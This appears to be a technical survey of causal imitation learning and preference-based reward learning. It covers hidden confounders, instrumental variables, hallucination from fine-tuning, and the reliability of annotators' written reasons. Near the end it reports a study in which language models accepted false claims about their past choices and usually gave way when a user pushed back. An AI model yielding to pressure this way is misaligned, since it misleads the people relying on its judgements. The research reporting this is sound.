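Giving the learner every recorded variable can introduce misleading associations by opening a path that was closed. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulate a four-legged robot in a windy maze. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects whether the robot reaches its goal. Wind and orientation may be unrelated in general but become related once we know the compass reading. If the needle points east and the robot faces north, the wind is probably pushing the needle. A learner that uses the compass therefore picks up associations between the wind and the demonstrator's turns, and these fail when the wind changes.

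The sequential test excludes the compass. The demonstrator reached the goal in 46% of attempts on average across two mazes for this robot and two for a simulated humanoid with a similar misleading sensor. The best method that excluded the misleading sensor succeeded in 42% of attempts, and the best that included it succeeded in 3%. Even with the right inputs, behavioural cloning did nearly as well as the demonstrator only in the robot's smaller maze. It fell behind in the larger one because small errors took it to places that no demonstration covered.

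While the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, learners that used the compass scored about as well as those that didn't, and sometimes better. Testing under familiar conditions would not have revealed the problem. The successful learners avoided it because Tagor and colleagues gave them the correct causal graph. Someone analysing hospital records would have to assume one.

### Causal inverse reinforcement learning

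A copy that passes the test performs only as well as the demonstrator. A learner that infers a reward can do better than the demonstrator if it knows something about the reward's form. In one of Ruan and colleagues' examples, a driver accelerates at random and scores 0.5. The learner doesn't know the exact reward, but it knows that accelerating is good in one kind of traffic and bad in the other, so it can ignore the driver's example, choose the right action each time and score 1.

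Hidden information can make this method fail too. In another example, the driver hears a car horn that the drone does not record, and always responds correctly. The average reward is then 1 for every recorded combination of traffic and acceleration, because the driver chose each acceleration only when it was right. A reward function that values all actions equally fits these averages exactly. A learner that accepts this function has no basis for choosing between actions, and it scores 0.5.

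Ruan and colleagues' remedy, causal IRL, has the learner consider every causal model $M$ that fits both the graph and the data. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{M}\;\left(E_M[Y]-E_M[Y|do(\pi)]\right),$$

where $E_M[Y]$ is the demonstrator's average reward in that model and $E_M[Y|do(\pi)]$ is what the learner would earn by following $\pi$. The inner step finds the world in which the learner falls furthest behind the demonstrator, and the outer step makes that shortfall as small as possible. If the result is zero or negative, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator in every world it considered.

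Searching all causal models is impractical, but the sequential test offers a shortcut. If some set of inputs passes and the learner removes every input that the test does not need, the shortfall becomes

$$\sum_{x,z} r(x,z)\left[\rho(x,z)-\rho_\pi(x,z)\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is how often the demonstrator takes action $x$ in recorded situation $z$, and $\rho_\pi$ is how often the learner would. Ordinary IRL algorithms solve problems of this form, so the learner can use them unchanged once it has chosen the right inputs. The formula can fail if the learner keeps unnecessary inputs.

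In simulations with a known graph, causal IRL beat the demonstrator, while copying with the right inputs only matched it. Ordinary copying and ordinary IRL did worse than either. One test used recorded motorway data, but the researchers supplied the reward function themselves and told the causal IRL learner that this function always moved in one direction. The test therefore shows how much such knowledge helps if it is correct, but not how often a learner will have it.

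### When no set of inputs passes

A graph is hard to defend when nobody knows what the demonstrator saw. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), asks what a learner can guarantee if hidden factors may affect any action and its consequences. It uses worst-case bounds of the kind Manski developed. With rewards between 0 and 1, the true average reward for action $x$ in state $s$ satisfies

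$$\tilde r\,P(x|s)\;\le\;r(s,x)\;\le\;\tilde r\,P(x|s)+1-P(x|s),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the average reward when the demonstrator took that action. At the lower limit, the action is worthless in every case where the demonstrator chose something else.

The clinic is exactly at this limit. Even if the learner knew that patients on A gained 10 and patients on B gained 1, the value of giving everyone A could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10, on a scale of 0 to 10. The true value is 2.5. That is the most any policy can achieve without using blood pressure, so no such policy can match the doctors.

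The paper proves that this happens generally. When a hidden factor may affect both the reward and the next state, and the demonstrator takes each action at least some of the time, the data always fit at least one world in which every policy the learner could follow does worse than the demonstrator. A learner may still do well in the actual world, but no algorithm can guarantee this from demonstrations alone.

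Guarantees become possible if the hidden factor affects only the reward or only the next state. If it affects only the reward, the learner can predict where its actions will lead. It gives less credit to actions that the demonstrator seldom took in a given state, since their success may have depended on the hidden factor. It can make up for the lost credit by steering towards states with higher rewards. The guarantee can't apply to a one-off decision such as the clinic's, which offers no better states to steer towards.

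If the hidden factor affects only the next state, the learner instead plans for the worst pattern of transitions that fits the data. Ruan and colleagues tested this version on a task built from intensive-care records and the other on simulated driving. Both did better than ordinary imitation methods. For the intensive-care task, they assumed that unrecorded facts affected a patient's later condition but not the reward, which represented avoiding death. This assumption is plausible only if the recorded condition captures everything that matters for survival.

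### Noise that the demonstrator didn't see either

These methods treat a hidden factor as something the demonstrator responded to. But a record can also contain disturbances that changed the action without the demonstrator's knowledge, and a learner should not copy those. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate the two with an example about airline fares. Pricing managers know about seasons and events that the dataset omits. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final fare, but the managers don't know these costs when they set their profit margin. The recorded action is

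$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t,u_t^o)+u_t^\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the managers' rule, $s_t$ the recorded situation, $u_t^o$ what only they saw, and $u_t^\varepsilon$ the noise that nobody saw.

The fare history helps with the first hidden term. Unusually high fares over the past month suggest that the managers know about a busy season, so a learner that uses the history can partly infer what the managers saw. At best, it can match their average action given that history.

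But the noise makes the history misleading. Suppose the managers raise this week's fare by 50 cents for every dollar last week's fare was above normal, and last week's fare varied for two unrelated, equally large reasons. One is a trend visible in older records, and the other is a rise in costs that also adds the same amount to this week's fare. A learner that predicts this week's fare from last week's will estimate an increase of a full dollar for every dollar, because it counts the continuing effect of higher costs as part of the managers' response.

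Older records can correct this. If the learner uses only the part of last week's fare that the older trend predicts, it finds the correct 50 cents, because the trend is unrelated to the recent costs. Economists call a variable used in this way an *instrument*. It must be related to the input, unrelated to the noise, and have no effect on the action except through the input. Shao and colleagues assume that noise from $k$ steps ago is independent of today's noise, and use the history up to that point, $h_{t-k}$, as the instrument. The learner's policy then has to satisfy

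$$E\left[a_t-\pi(h_t)\,|\,h_{t-k}\right]=0.$$

For any given older history, the policy's average action must equal the average recorded action. The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to generate the most recent $k$ steps given the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated histories, because the same noise affects both the real recent history and the action the policy is trained to imitate.

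Under these assumptions, and a few technical ones, the learner's total reward over $T$ steps falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$T^2\left(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu+2\delta\right).$$

The first term combines the error left after training, $\varepsilon$, with the weakness of the instrument, $\nu$, and a constant $c$ that depends on the noise. The second, $\delta$, measures how much of the managers' private information the history does not reveal, and more data does not reduce it. The bound is loose for long tasks. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 500 over 500 steps, which is the largest possible total reward.

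Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a simulated fares task and three simulated robots, using 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In the robot tasks, the demonstrators saw a changing target speed that the records omitted, and wind-like noise disturbed the movements. DML-IL came closest to the demonstrator on all four tasks. A method that used instruments but did not infer the private information came second. Behavioural cloning did little better than acting at random on the fares task, and giving it the history barely helped. The learner therefore had to remove the noise before it could make use of the history.

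DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. In the fares simulation, seasonal demand changed about every 30 steps. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the usable history was so old that DML-IL did about as well as the method that ignored private information.

The learner also has to know how long the noise lasts, or at least an upper limit. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check in which the learner uses a past state as a trial instrument, fits a policy, and tests whether the unexplained part of the action is statistically independent of that state. In linear models the test works only if some of the variation is not normally distributed. If all of it is normal, every past state passes, including the invalid ones. Shao and colleagues also warn that noise often does not just add to the action, particularly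 in healthcare, and their method does not apply in those cases.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A learner that infers hidden facts from a demonstrator's actions can also go wrong when it starts to act, by treating its own actions as evidence of those facts. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of human drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car trained on their behaviour learns that fast driving means there is no ice, and may then take its own speed as evidence that the road is safe. Ortega and Braun described this kind of error, called causal delusion, in 2010.

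A learner that copies a better-informed demonstrator can go wrong by treating its own choices as though the demonstrator had made them. In a gambling example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A learner with no information picks a machine at random and wins nothing. Given that loss, the chance that this machine is the best is 8%. But if the learner treats its choice as the demonstrator's, it calculates a 33% chance, twice as high as for any other machine. It therefore tends to play the same machine again, and counts each repetition as further evidence that the machine is the best.

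The solution is to infer the hidden fact $\theta$ only from how the environment responds:

$$P(\theta|\text{history})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,\theta).$$

This formula does not include the demonstrator's probability of choosing each action. In practice, Vuorio and colleagues let the learner act in the environment and train a model to infer $\theta$ from the results. The learner doesn't know $\theta$, so its actions can't reveal $\theta$. They then apply this model to the demonstrations and train a policy to copy the demonstrator given the inferred $\theta$.

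On the slot machines, the method matched the ideal version of this rule. It was also tested on three control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls might be swapped. On two of them it did as well as DAgger, a method that asks the demonstrator what to do in each new situation, and on the third it came close. Ordinary copying did much worse. DML-IL could be open to the same delusion, because its policy reads a history that includes its own earlier actions, and $\delta$ measures only what the history reveals when the demonstrator is acting.

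### Two imperfect measurements

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) describes a method called CausIL, which uses two *proxies* instead of trying to infer the hidden fact in each case. Proxies are recorded variables that are related to the hidden fact but don't measure it exactly. One is a noisy measurement and the other is the previous recorded state.

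Suppose doctors treat severely ill patients with a fast heart rate and leave mildly ill ones untreated, but the record omits severity. It does contain the result of an unreliable blood test. Among patients whose heart rate is fast now, the learner compares those whose heart rate was also fast an hour ago with those whose heart rate was normal then:

| Heart rate an hour ago | Positive tests | Treated |
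|---|---|---|
| Fast | 75% | 90% |
| Normal | 55% | 50% |

The treatment rate rises by two points for each extra point of positive tests. In a population where 50% of patients test positive, whatever their heart rate, the learner concludes that doctors would treat 40% of patients if everyone's heart rate were fast and their severity stayed the same. This is correct if 40% of patients are severely ill and the test is positive for 80% of severe and 30% of mild cases. The learner doesn't need to know any of those three figures.

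CausIL then chooses the action that doctors would take most often in this imagined population, which is not to treat. But if the two groups in the table are equally large, doctors treat 70% of the patients who actually have a fast heart rate, so ordinary copying of the most common action would match the doctors' choices 70% of the time, and CausIL only 30%. CausIL is designed to ignore what a fast heart rate indicates about severity, because this link may differ at another hospital. This protects the policy when conditions change but can make it worse if they stay the same. At the original clinic, CausIL's target would be B for everyone, which averages 0.75.

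Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on real intensive-care measurements. The dataset did not include treatments, so they generated them with a rule that used blood lactate, and gave the learner only a noisy lactate reading. CausIL made fewer errors than ordinary copying when they changed the mix of patients or the noise in the reading. The table compares what the three approaches to hidden factors require.

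| Method | Can the hidden factor change during a task? | What the learner needs besides the demonstrations | What must reveal the hidden factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DML-IL | Yes | A limit on how long the noise lasts | The history before the recent noise |
| Vuorio and colleagues | No | Practice in the real environment or a simulator | The environment's responses to actions |
| CausIL | Yes | Nothing, if the record includes a suitable noisy measurement | Two proxies, at least as detailed as the factor itself |

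In medicine, the need for practice is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because the learner would have to experiment on patients. CausIL avoids this, but it requires that the noisy measurement of the hidden factor be unrelated to the recorded states once that factor is held fixed. This condition would fail if nurses repeated a blood test whenever a patient's heart rate looked alarming and recorded only the worst result.

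### Training language models on facts they don't know

People who write answers for a language model to copy know things that the model doesn't. Suppose an annotator is answering a question about a scientist's birth year, which the model can only narrow down to ten equally likely years. The annotator looks up the year and states it without hedging. Over many such examples, the model learns to answer with a definite year. When asked about a new scientist it knows equally little about, it names one of ten possible years and is wrong nine times out of ten.

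Leo Gao made an early version of this argument in the 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that copies people learns to express their level of confidence instead of its own. If they know more than it does, it becomes overconfident, and if they know less, it learns to express doubt about things it knows. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) discusses a related argument by John Schulman for training models by reinforcement as well as by example. A developer who scores the model's own answers doesn't need to know in advance which facts it has learned. If a question asks for a year, the model might get 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Guessing among ten equally likely years would then average −0.8 points, so the model does better to admit ignorance. This works only if the person or program giving the scores can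 tell which answers are right.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested part of the argument in 2024 by varying how many of the facts in a model's training examples were new to it. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), they found that the model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and that once it had learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had learned before this training. Kang and colleagues, also in 2024, found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers it had seen for unfamiliar questions in training. If those training answers were "I don't know", the model tended to give that answer too.

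Kang and colleagues' result is better evidence for Gao's argument than Gekhman and colleagues' result, because it shows the model copying a way of responding to questions it can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues found errors about things the model had known before, which the new facts could have caused by disturbing the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence of such disturbance, in which a model that learns a new answer becomes more likely to produce it in unrelated contexts.

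*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the problem mainly as a kind of forgetting. It compares three possible causes: copying, limited capacity, and interference between facts. Its main remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model for moving too far from the answers it would have given before training. The model still learns the new facts but makes fewer errors about old ones. This suggests that copying doesn't fully explain those errors, since the training answers still contain facts the model didn't know. If the developer only wants to teach a task or a style, freezing some of the model's parameters also reduces errors, though the model then learns fewer new facts.

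Another option is to choose examples that match what the model has already learned. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that training a model on text it had generated and classified as true often made it more accurate than training it on verified text from elsewhere. But the model then learns nothing from the annotators' extra knowledge. Some errors would also remain. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that even a well-calibrated model must hallucinate certain kinds of facts at some minimum rate.

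## Asking for reasons, and how far to trust them

A developer who pays annotators can ask for some of the reasons missing from the record by adding a box to the form for why they preferred an answer. A written reason can show whether someone chose an answer for its accuracy or its tone, even if the more accurate answer always had the tone they liked. But people choose which reasons to give, and they don't always know why they chose something.

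### What public datasets contain

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, contains no written reasons and doesn't show which annotator gave which label. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare HH-RLHF with PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) and with their own dataset, Community Alignment.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
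|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels linked to individual annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons by the median annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Written feedback | None | On each conversation | Reasons for 44% of comparisons |

PRISM has the most detail about what people said they wanted. Before seeing any answers, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity from 0 to 100, and described in their own words what an AI model should do. After each conversation, they rated how much these qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite of the first answers. *Drift* (2025) cautions that how people describe themselves may not match the point of view they take when annotating.

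In a fourth dataset, from Nvidia, annotators wrote reasons for every preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge most pairs of answers, with no option to call them equally good. They averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely, and left out of training the 22% whose average rounded to zero. These steps raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. The steps also removed many disagreements that written reasons might have explained, such as one annotator spotting an error that the others missed.

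### Using a reason to find the feature that mattered

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReCouPLe, a method for learning from reasons. In its main example, a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes. In every training comparison the larger cube is red, so a reward model can fit the labels perfectly by rewarding red. It then fails when the larger cube is blue. The annotator's reason, "the cube is larger", could prevent this failure.

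ReCouPLe first uses a frozen language model to turn two pieces of text into lists of numbers: $\theta$ for the description of the task and $\psi$ for the reason. A neural network turns each recorded movement of the robot into a list of the same length, $\phi$, and the reward is the product $\phi\cdot\theta$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

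$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

This divides the reward into $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$, which the reason accounts for, and $\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$, which it doesn't. Training encourages the first part to predict the annotator's choice on its own under the Bradley-Terry model. The strict version of ReCouPLe also penalises any difference between the two movements in the second part. If the preferred movement scores 3 on the first part and 2 on the second, and the other scores 1 and 0.5, the first part gives the preferred movement an 88% chance of being chosen, and the penalty is $(2 - 0.5)^2 = 2.25$. The looser version only encourages the difference in the first part to be larger than the difference in the second. Both versions also limit how much of the total reward the first part can make up.

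The table shows how often each reward model ranked the correct movement higher after the researchers swapped the cubes' colours. They trained the models on two tasks, picking up the larger cube and placing it in a bin.

| Training | Pick, colours swapped | Place, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons, each task separately | 54% | 83% |
| No reasons, both tasks together | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons used as a second prediction target | 62% | 80% |
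| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |

With camera images instead of a list of positions, sizes and colours, the model trained without reasons was right only 17% of the time on the picking task, so it was mostly following colour. Strict ReCouPLe was right 71% of the time, and 96% when it learned from four tasks. But it did worse than training without reasons on a cube-pulling task that used positions and colours, scoring 86% compared with 91%.

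The formula doesn't specify which feature of the scene is size. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have represented colour along the reason's direction and still met every training objective. But in the placing task the larger cube was blue, and the same sentence was given as the reason. Size is the simplest feature that fits that sentence in both tasks. ReCouPLe therefore needs the misleading feature to vary across comparisons that share a reason.

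In a second set of tasks, the reasons varied and included "lifts puck cleanly" and "guides puck past wall". On a task that none of the models had trained on, strict ReCouPLe scored 66%, compared with 55% without reasons. In a test with misleading background colours, the looser version scored 79% on a pushing task, compared with 71% for the strict version and 37% for training without reasons. The strict version treats everything the annotator didn't mention as irrelevant. This suits the cubes, but it would be wrong if an annotator valued both accuracy and politeness but wrote only "more accurate".

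Reasons may not be needed for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of them, strict ReCouPLe still scored 78% on the colour-swapped picking task. But every comparison in that test had the same reason, so the missing ones would have added nothing. All the preferences and reasons also came from a computer program. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable, but none of their tests measures how quickly the method gets worse as more reasons become false.

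Results with human reasons are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write a justification like the annotators' and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while the same model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Training with justifications raised the score from 80.0 to 82.2 on the test's hard chat questions, which most resemble the training data, but lowered it from 90.9 to 84.9 on mathematics and coding. They caution that they had only about 6,600 training examples and that more structured reasons might work better. Their model also learned to imitate explanations, whereas ReCouPLe uses a reason to restrict what the reward can depend on.

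### Guessing the reasons afterwards

Most datasets don't record reasons, so some researchers ask a language model to supply them. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), GPT-4o reads the prompt, both answers and the label, and infers what probably led to the choice. It picks one of five features for each of five dimensions. For style, the options are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. This gives every label a full set of reasons, even if the annotator was guessing.

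*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes Inverse Constitutional AI, which works on a whole dataset. A language model suggests principles that could explain individual labels, and the method keeps those that best predict the other labels. But a principle can predict labels well even if it was nobody's reason for choosing them. In the cube example, "choose the red one" and "choose the larger one" predict every training label equally well.

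Bell and colleagues give an example from the Nvidia data. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers politely express confusion. The annotator preferred the second, which is longer and repeats the two nonsense words. The annotator wrote that the first seemed "a little snarky" and dismissive because it included a request to rephrase in English. Without that explanation, the obvious guess would be that the annotator wanted more detail.

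More capable language models would make better guesses, but they would face the same limit. Let $D$ be the prompt, the answers and the label, $h$ the annotator's actual reason, and $g$ the reason the model suggests. The model has no access to the annotator except through $D$, so

$$P(h|D,g) = P(h|D).$$

A model's suggested reason can help only if the learner doesn't already know how common each reason is in such cases. The suggestion then gives the learner a useful hypothesis, based on what the model has learned about people in general. At the clinic, a model that read a chart and a prescription for A could suggest low blood pressure, side effects from B or a request from the patient. All three are plausible, but none is evidence about this patient.

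Some methods check their guesses, but it matters what they check them against. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) looks for recurring differences between the answers that language-model judges compare. GPT-5.1 describes each difference after seeing five examples, and a second model tests the description on 100 further pairs. This shows that the description fits the answers, but not that the difference caused the judge's choices.

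Bell and colleagues' method starts from the annotators' written reasons and adds general statements of values from PRISM. People preferred the resulting principles to those from Inverse Constitutional AI. The comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed, because the PRISM statements could account for some of the preference.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Written reasons are useful only to the extent that annotators know why they chose an answer. Psychologists have doubted that people know their own reasons since at least 1977, when Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. The annotators of the Nvidia data also slightly favoured the second answer, by 41.6% to 36.5%. Wang and colleagues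 think this may be because of its position, although stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators' reasons by adapting an experiment on choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the one the participant had chosen as better, and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

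It would be wrong to conclude that the other 91% of reasons were inventions. Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described:

| What the justification described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer the participant had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

More people described their real choice than defended the substitute. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some noticed without objecting. The page didn't show the other answer, so participants had to rely on memory. They also may not have cared much about the choice, since they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Language models did the initial sorting, with some manual checks.

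The 21% are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use written reasons. One participant chose an accurate answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one for being "specific and accurate" when it was neither. When people didn't notice a swap, their justifications were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as long to write, so a developer can't identify an invented reason by how detailed it is.

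In a separate experiment that didn't use the participants' swapped choices, Wu flipped a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two small reward models on them. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers for one model, and flipping 33% halved it for the other. Accuracy on untouched test data changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

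Much of this follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If 90% of people prefer an answer, its score leads by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Flipping 16% of the labels at random reduces the 90% to 77% and the lead to about 1.2. Random flips at this rate shrink the leads without reversing the ideal ranking, so accuracy should change little if there is enough data. Flipping 50% makes the labels random, and Wu found that choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers was then no better than choosing one at random.

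Label flips can do more damage when they aren't random. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the closest scores, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 20% after the same number of random flips. Wu argues that annotators are most easily confused when the scores are close, but the supporting evidence comes from language models acting as judges, not from the human study.

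In the human study, the swap came after the participant had chosen, so the original label was still correct. In an ordinary dataset, choice blindness would corrupt the reason but not the label. It would affect the reward model only if the developer trained on the reasons, as ReCouPLe does, or if the choices were as unstable as the justifications. The study doesn't measure how stable the choices were, because nobody judged the same pair twice.

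Using language models as annotators wouldn't avoid the problem. Wu told 15 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim when their original reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When a user instead said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model agreed 91% of the time.

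### What people say they want and what they reward

Reasons can also be sincere but too vague to help a learner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, were related to the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of the surveyed qualities.

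People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that *other* participants thought were strong on it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on the text-based measure of the same quality. Someone who writes "I chose it because it was more helpful" may be accurately reporting an impression without knowing what caused it. That is a problem for a learner, which has to connect the reward to something in the text.

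Specific requests were more useful. Participants who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Asking "What would you change about this answer?" may therefore produce better data than asking which values matter. The practical benefit could still be small. In Chen and colleagues' study, knowing about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11 points.

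### The reasons that people leave out

People may also leave out a reason because it is embarrassing or hard to put into words. Suppose annotators choose 600 answers because they are accurate and 400 because they are flattering. If they explain 60% of the first group and 15% of the second, the dataset has 360 reasons about accuracy and 60 about flattery. Accuracy then accounts for about 86% of the recorded reasons but only 60% of the choices. Explanations were also uneven in the hospital where doctors explained departures from protocol more often than routine choices, but here the chance of an explanation depends on the reason itself. The reasons are therefore missing not at random, and the size of the resulting error can't be determined from the labels.

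Requiring a reason for every choice would leave no blanks, but the reasons might not supply the missing information. Wu required one on every swapped trial, and over a third of the justifications were as unspecific as "Good response. I like it". PRISM let participants mark a quality as not applicable when they explained a choice. One quality was whether the answer reflected their values, and participants marked it as not applicable 21% of the time in conversations on subjects they chose.

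The reasons people give also depend on the answers they see. Bell and colleagues point out that annotators rarely mention a principle the model already follows. People comparing two harmless answers have no need to mention harmlessness, so a learner that counted reasons would infer that they hardly cared about it. Bell and colleagues found that concerns about safety and fairness were much more common in PRISM's general statements than in the reasons given in the Nvidia data.

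### Asking about beliefs before the choice

A developer can ask what people believe instead of why they chose. Manski has long argued that economists should ask people for probabilities instead of assuming what they expect. Before prescribing, the doctors at the clinic could write down their estimate of the chance that the patient has low blood pressure. If they prescribe A whenever the estimate is above 9% and B whenever it is lower, A must be worth about ten times as much to a patient who needs it as B is to the others.

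This works only if the doctors are sometimes unsure. If they always know the pressure, their answers won't reveal the ratio. A learner could still copy the doctors correctly, because the answers would supply the missing fact for each patient.

The timing matters because people who have already chosen may adjust their stated beliefs to fit the choice. But asking beforehand may draw their attention to something they would have ignored. A developer can check for this by asking only a random half of the annotators and comparing the two groups' choices. Asking beforehand would also help with flattery. If annotators first judged whether the praise in an answer was accurate, the developer could separate those who believed it from those who enjoyed it without believing it.

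### Assigning prompts and information at random

Assigning prompts at random avoids relying on people's insight into their own motives. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people in five countries, each participant judged answers to 20 prompts drawn at random from 60. What participants wanted couldn't influence which prompts they judged, whereas in HH-RLHF it did. Community Alignment combines assigned prompts with ones that annotators wrote, so researchers can compare the same person's choices in both settings.

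The answers that annotators choose between also have to reflect different values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers independently from a model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, so an annotator who wanted such an answer usually had no way to show it. When the researchers asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

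A developer can also control what annotators know. Suppose a random half of them see a fact-check of both answers. If 70% of those who don't see it prefer a confident but false answer, and only 20% of those who do see it prefer that answer, most of the preference came from a mistaken belief. The two groups have the same goals on average because they were split at random, and the developer has a record of who saw the fact-check. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of knowledge annotators already have, such as a doctor's experience.

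Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran an experiment of this kind. Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. One sensible way to do this is to add up the points along each path, which the researchers call partial return. Another is to count the points lost through the path's decisions compared with perfect play, which is called regret.

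Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. One path goes three moves towards it and scores −3. The other goes three moves away, collects three coins and scores 0. The second path has the higher partial return, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from its destination instead of seven, so the best possible final score is 37 instead of 40. Regret is therefore 3 for the second path and 0 for the first. If people chose the first path, a learner that assumed they were adding up points would infer that they disliked coins.

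The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the data they analysed, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. The first two groups' choices followed the number they were shown more closely than the third group's did, although nobody had told them to use it, and the effect was statistically significant in both groups. Reward functions learned from these choices also led to near-optimal play more often, at almost every dataset size, when the learner assumed the matching rule.

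All three groups had learned the same scoring rules, so the information on the screen changed their choices without changing the goal they had been taught. But participants may have taken the displayed number as a hint about how the researchers wanted them to judge, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing it corrected a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that a learner would normally be trying to find.

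They also tried two methods that don't require showing these numbers. Teaching people to calculate partial return or regret changed their choices in the same game, but teaching regret had no clear effect when they moved to a different one. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return by a small but significant amount, with nine people in each group. A dataset should therefore include the exact wording of the question and everything that was on the annotator's screen. This record takes almost no space to store and doesn't rely on anyone's memory.
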